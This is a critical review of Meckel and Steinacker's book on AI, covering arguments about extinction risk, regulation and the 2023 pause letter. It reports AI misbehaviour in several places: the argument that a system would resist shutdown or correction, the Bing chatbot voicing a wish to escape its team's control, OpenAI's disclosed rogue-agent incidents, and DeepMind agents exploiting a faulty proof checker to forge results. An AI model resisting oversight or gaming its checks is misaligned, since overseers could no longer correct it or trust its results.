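The paragraph grows out of a play on words. The chapter's motto is "abracadabra", which the authors trace to an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "I create while I speak". They point out that J. K. Rowling turned it into a killing curse in the Harry Potter novels. Many people, they write, suspect a similar destructive force in large language models. Their version of the fear has four steps:

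1. Language models are a step towards AGI, which will at some point be superior to people in everything.
2. The AGI reprograms itself.
3. It pursues goals of its own, and people may not approve of them.
4. People are "merely collateral damage" along the way.

Meckel and Steinacker cite Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about the new models. They quote him as saying that humanity is only a passing phase in the development of intelligence. At a conference that month, Hinton had made the much weaker claim that this was "quite conceivable".

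The four steps don't explain why a very capable machine would harm anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the usual reasons. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal a system has, it will achieve more of it if it keeps running and gains resources, so it has a reason to resist attempts to switch it off or correct it. If it has also improved itself far beyond human intelligence, it can probably foresee those attempts. The argument doesn't need a machine that hates people, so "collateral damage" is a fair summary.

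Meckel and Steinacker challenge none of these steps, though all are open to criticism, especially the idea of rapid self-improvement. They go straight on to Keller's 1931 story about the library of human brains, which they introduce as "such a scenario".

Keller's story describes a different scenario, since his machine has no goals and doesn't reprogram itself. On its first trial, the owner types in five words, including "education" and "Australia", and the machine responds that now is the time for all good men to come to the aid of their party, a sentence typists used for practice. The surgeon asks whether this is the collected wisdom of 500 brains. A rich, unscrupulous man is responsible for all the killing in the story, and his invention doesn't work. Meckel and Steinacker then turn to how humanity can preserve its knowledge, without answering the fear of AGI.

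Moving from Hinton to a pulp magazine may suggest to readers that the fear belongs in fiction. Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, notes that uncontrollable AI was long a theme only in science fiction. He also notes that politicians and the media took it up mainly after the success of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Intelligence, consciousness and the two scenarios

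Chapters 10 and 11 cover how intelligent AI is and what it feels like to be an AI. NEXT Conference's review doesn't discuss these chapters separately, but it reports the book's view that people differ from machines through their bodies, with "emotions, hormones, digestion", and that a machine doesn't become human however intelligent it gets. Meckel and Steinacker also warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who think of themselves as machines make themselves more machine-like.

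This has little to do with the fear of AGI. A chess program beats its opponents without hormones or enjoyment, and a system that pursued a harmful goal wouldn't need feelings either. The warning about machine-like people is about a slower loss, in which humanity survives but gives up part of what it values about itself.

The title of Chapter 13 mentions "two scenarios and a glimmer of hope", but neither the title nor NEXT Conference's review describes the scenarios. They may well resemble the hopeful and the dark future in the prologue, but this is a guess.

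The darker of the two possibilities can also be an existential risk. The term covers both extinction and a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, and the philosopher Toby Ord includes a dystopia from which there is no recovery. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction because most of the AI debate concerns extinction. Under the wider definition, the danger described in the prologue, that people hand their freedom to machines and operators, would qualify if they could never get it back. Meckel and Steinacker take this possibility more seriously than extinction.

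### From "tool" to "nothing to fear"

In the hardcover's blurb, the publisher goes further than Meckel and Steinacker do in chapter 1, assuring readers that they need not fear being "abolished as humans" because what AI does originates with people. The paperback's blurb leaves out this reason. "Abolished as humans" could mean extinction or merely becoming superfluous.

The reason doesn't support the assurance in either sense. A forest fire may be entirely due to how a camper handled a match, but that doesn't help anyone put it out. People can likewise cause what a system does without being able to stop it, and the fear about AGI is that they won't be able to.

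An obedient system is not necessarily safe either. Swoboda and colleagues describe a danger from accidents and misuse as well as from systems with goals of their own. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI tool designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons when instructed to.

A better argument for calm would be that the systems are too limited to be dangerous. Sarah Spiekermann makes this argument in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025). She calls the models "probability machines" that can't think, and she doesn't expect them to wipe out humanity soon. Meckel and Steinacker never state this argument in chapter 1, but the office-tower sum and the Bing chat they describe there are evidence for it.

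Meckel and Steinacker use a calculation to show that language models can't really calculate. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The office tower in the book has a similar number of staff, 9,600. At the book's rate of eight hours a day and 250 days a year, 88 hours from 10,000 workers come to 440 working years.

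The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, turning a method into a checked proof takes far more than looking up an answer. The limits that Meckel and Steinacker saw in 2023 therefore can't support an argument that AI is safe now. But the proof isn't evidence of danger either, because people set the agents a problem and the agents solved it, as a tool should.

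The Bing chat is more troubling. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its team controlling it and that it wanted to be powerful. Meckel and Steinacker may be right that this was only imitation. Little came of it in 2023 because the chatbot could only write back to Kevin Roose. An agent can also run programs, open files and send messages. A system that has learned from human texts how people who resent control talk has probably also learned what they do next, and it could do the same without resenting anything.

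By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Google DeepMind had a similar experience with 100 agents that were supposed to prove mathematical theorems. One of them found a gap in the system that checked the proofs, and 27 minutes later the agents had cheated on every open problem, Tim Stockhausen reported on ingenieur.de in September 2026. Some agents exposed the fraud but couldn't stop it.

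None of these cases comes close to human extinction. Nineteen cases are also few compared with everything OpenAI's agents do, though a company's own list can't show how many it missed. Still, when Google's researchers wanted proofs, the agents forged them without being told to cheat. One can say this "goes back to" the people who built a faulty checking system. But if that is enough to make AI a tool, the tool thesis is true of every machine and gives no reason to worry less about AI.

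Meckel and Steinacker make the thesis harder to defend by expecting AI to become cognitively superior. People control their tools partly because they understand more than the tools do. Without that advantage, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), people who build more powerful systems that they can't control will have no more say over their own existence than chimpanzees have against humans. Asked whether the probability of extinction was as high as 50 per cent, Russell said yes and cited an estimate of between 5 and 50 per cent by Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI. An estimate with a tenfold range is very uncertain, but even its lower end would justify more than the one paragraph that chapter 1 gives to the fear of extinction.

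### The regulation chapter and its priorities

Chapter 12 surveys AI regulation in the European Union, the United States, China and globally as of the end of 2023. NEXT Conference reports that Meckel and Steinacker favour regulation because it creates a reliable framework for innovation. This is plausible, since a hospital will buy diagnostic software more readily if it knows who is liable for the software's errors. Meckel and Steinacker believe that people can use such rules to write "technology and even world history".

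According to the review, the chapter's closing plea to address immediate risks covers content moderation, sustainability, discrimination, data protection and liability. For most of these, a regulator can identify a responsible company and a person who was harmed. The list does not include loss of control over AI. Liability would help a little even there, since a company that must pay for the damage its AI agents do has a reason to supervise them, but it would not help against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

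Meckel and Steinacker put immediate risks first, which places them close to one side of an older dispute. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. By then the White House and Downing Street were discussing extinction, and in November of that year the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

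Svenja Bergt's *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (2026) presents the AI researcher's view that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG in response to a *Spiegel* cover story on AI and war, likewise treats AI as a question of responsibility, not apocalypse. But such warnings are an odd way to escape responsibility, because an executive who has publicly said that the product might kill everyone can hardly claim ignorance later.

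Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into premises to test it. On their reading, critics claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Together, the critics argue, these effects draw attention away from real harm.

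They reply that the first effect lacks evidence. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. More money could also pay for work on both present and future risks. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and civil society groups. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. His affiliation doesn't make the reply wrong, but the reply does more to rebut the claim that alarm drives investment than to show that no distraction takes place.

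*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms.

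People can worry about both extinction and documented harms, but a ministry may not be able to work on both, because its staff and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

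Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 specialists, asked them to pick the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these as the most frequent choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
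| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have reached 12.5 per cent, so none stands out very far. Disinformation, lost consensus and concentrated power, three of the five risks, are central themes of the book. People who call for a focus on immediate risks can easily overlook the other two, although cyberattacks are clearly immediate.

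### What the pause letter asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the letter called for a verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the companies didn't agree to it. The letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023) reports that laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 1,400 people had signed by then, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

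Some signatories wanted a pause for reasons other than the risk of extinction. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, the computer scientist Holger Hoos says he wanted to use it to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules they needed. Meckel and Steinacker ask for something similar in chapter 12.

Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich opposed the letter in an interview with TUM (2023). He thought its talk of AGI distracted from the technologies then coming onto the market, and that nobody could enforce a worldwide moratorium or introduce the necessary rules within six months. He accepted the letter's main premise that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable and harmless, but he preferred to develop the technology and its safeguards together, step by step.

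The laboratories didn't stop. Three months later, Musk said he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

Meckel and Steinacker don't mention the letter in the prologue, chapter 1 or the opening of chapter 2, although they quote Hinton's warning from the same spring. Neither has a known public position on it. Their view of AI as a tool doesn't show whether they would support the letter, because people who regard medicines as useful still want companies to test them before selling them. Meckel's recent public remarks concern other topics. In its introduction to a November 2026 interview, Deutschlandfunk's *Miriam Meckel* (2026) reports her view that people already use AI for manipulation, but that it could also tie citizens more closely to democracy.

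### Pauses and rules since the book

OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own initiative, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company now trains such models without a live connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause lasted eleven days, compared with the six months in the letter, and did not bind competitors. It shows that a company can interrupt its most valuable work to fix a specific fault. A general pause is much harder to agree on because companies would have to stop before they know what the fault is.

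Verification is still the main obstacle to a pause. Anthropic rejects one-sided pauses because they would only change who is in the lead, stol.it reports. Its research institute wants to work with others on a system that would assure each developer that nobody was secretly continuing development. The 2023 letter left out such a system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that competition with China makes slowing down very difficult because an agreement could hardly be enforced.

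When Meckel and Steinacker finished their book, the EU's institutions had only just reached a political agreement on the AI Act. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems such as hiring software, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring software and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices. Rejected job applicants, who face the immediate risk that the book puts first, could therefore wait longer than originally planned for the main European remedy.

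The AI Act covers both present harms and loss of control. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble lists discrimination and disinformation among these risks, along with chemical weapons, models that copy themselves and failures to keep a system in line with human intentions.
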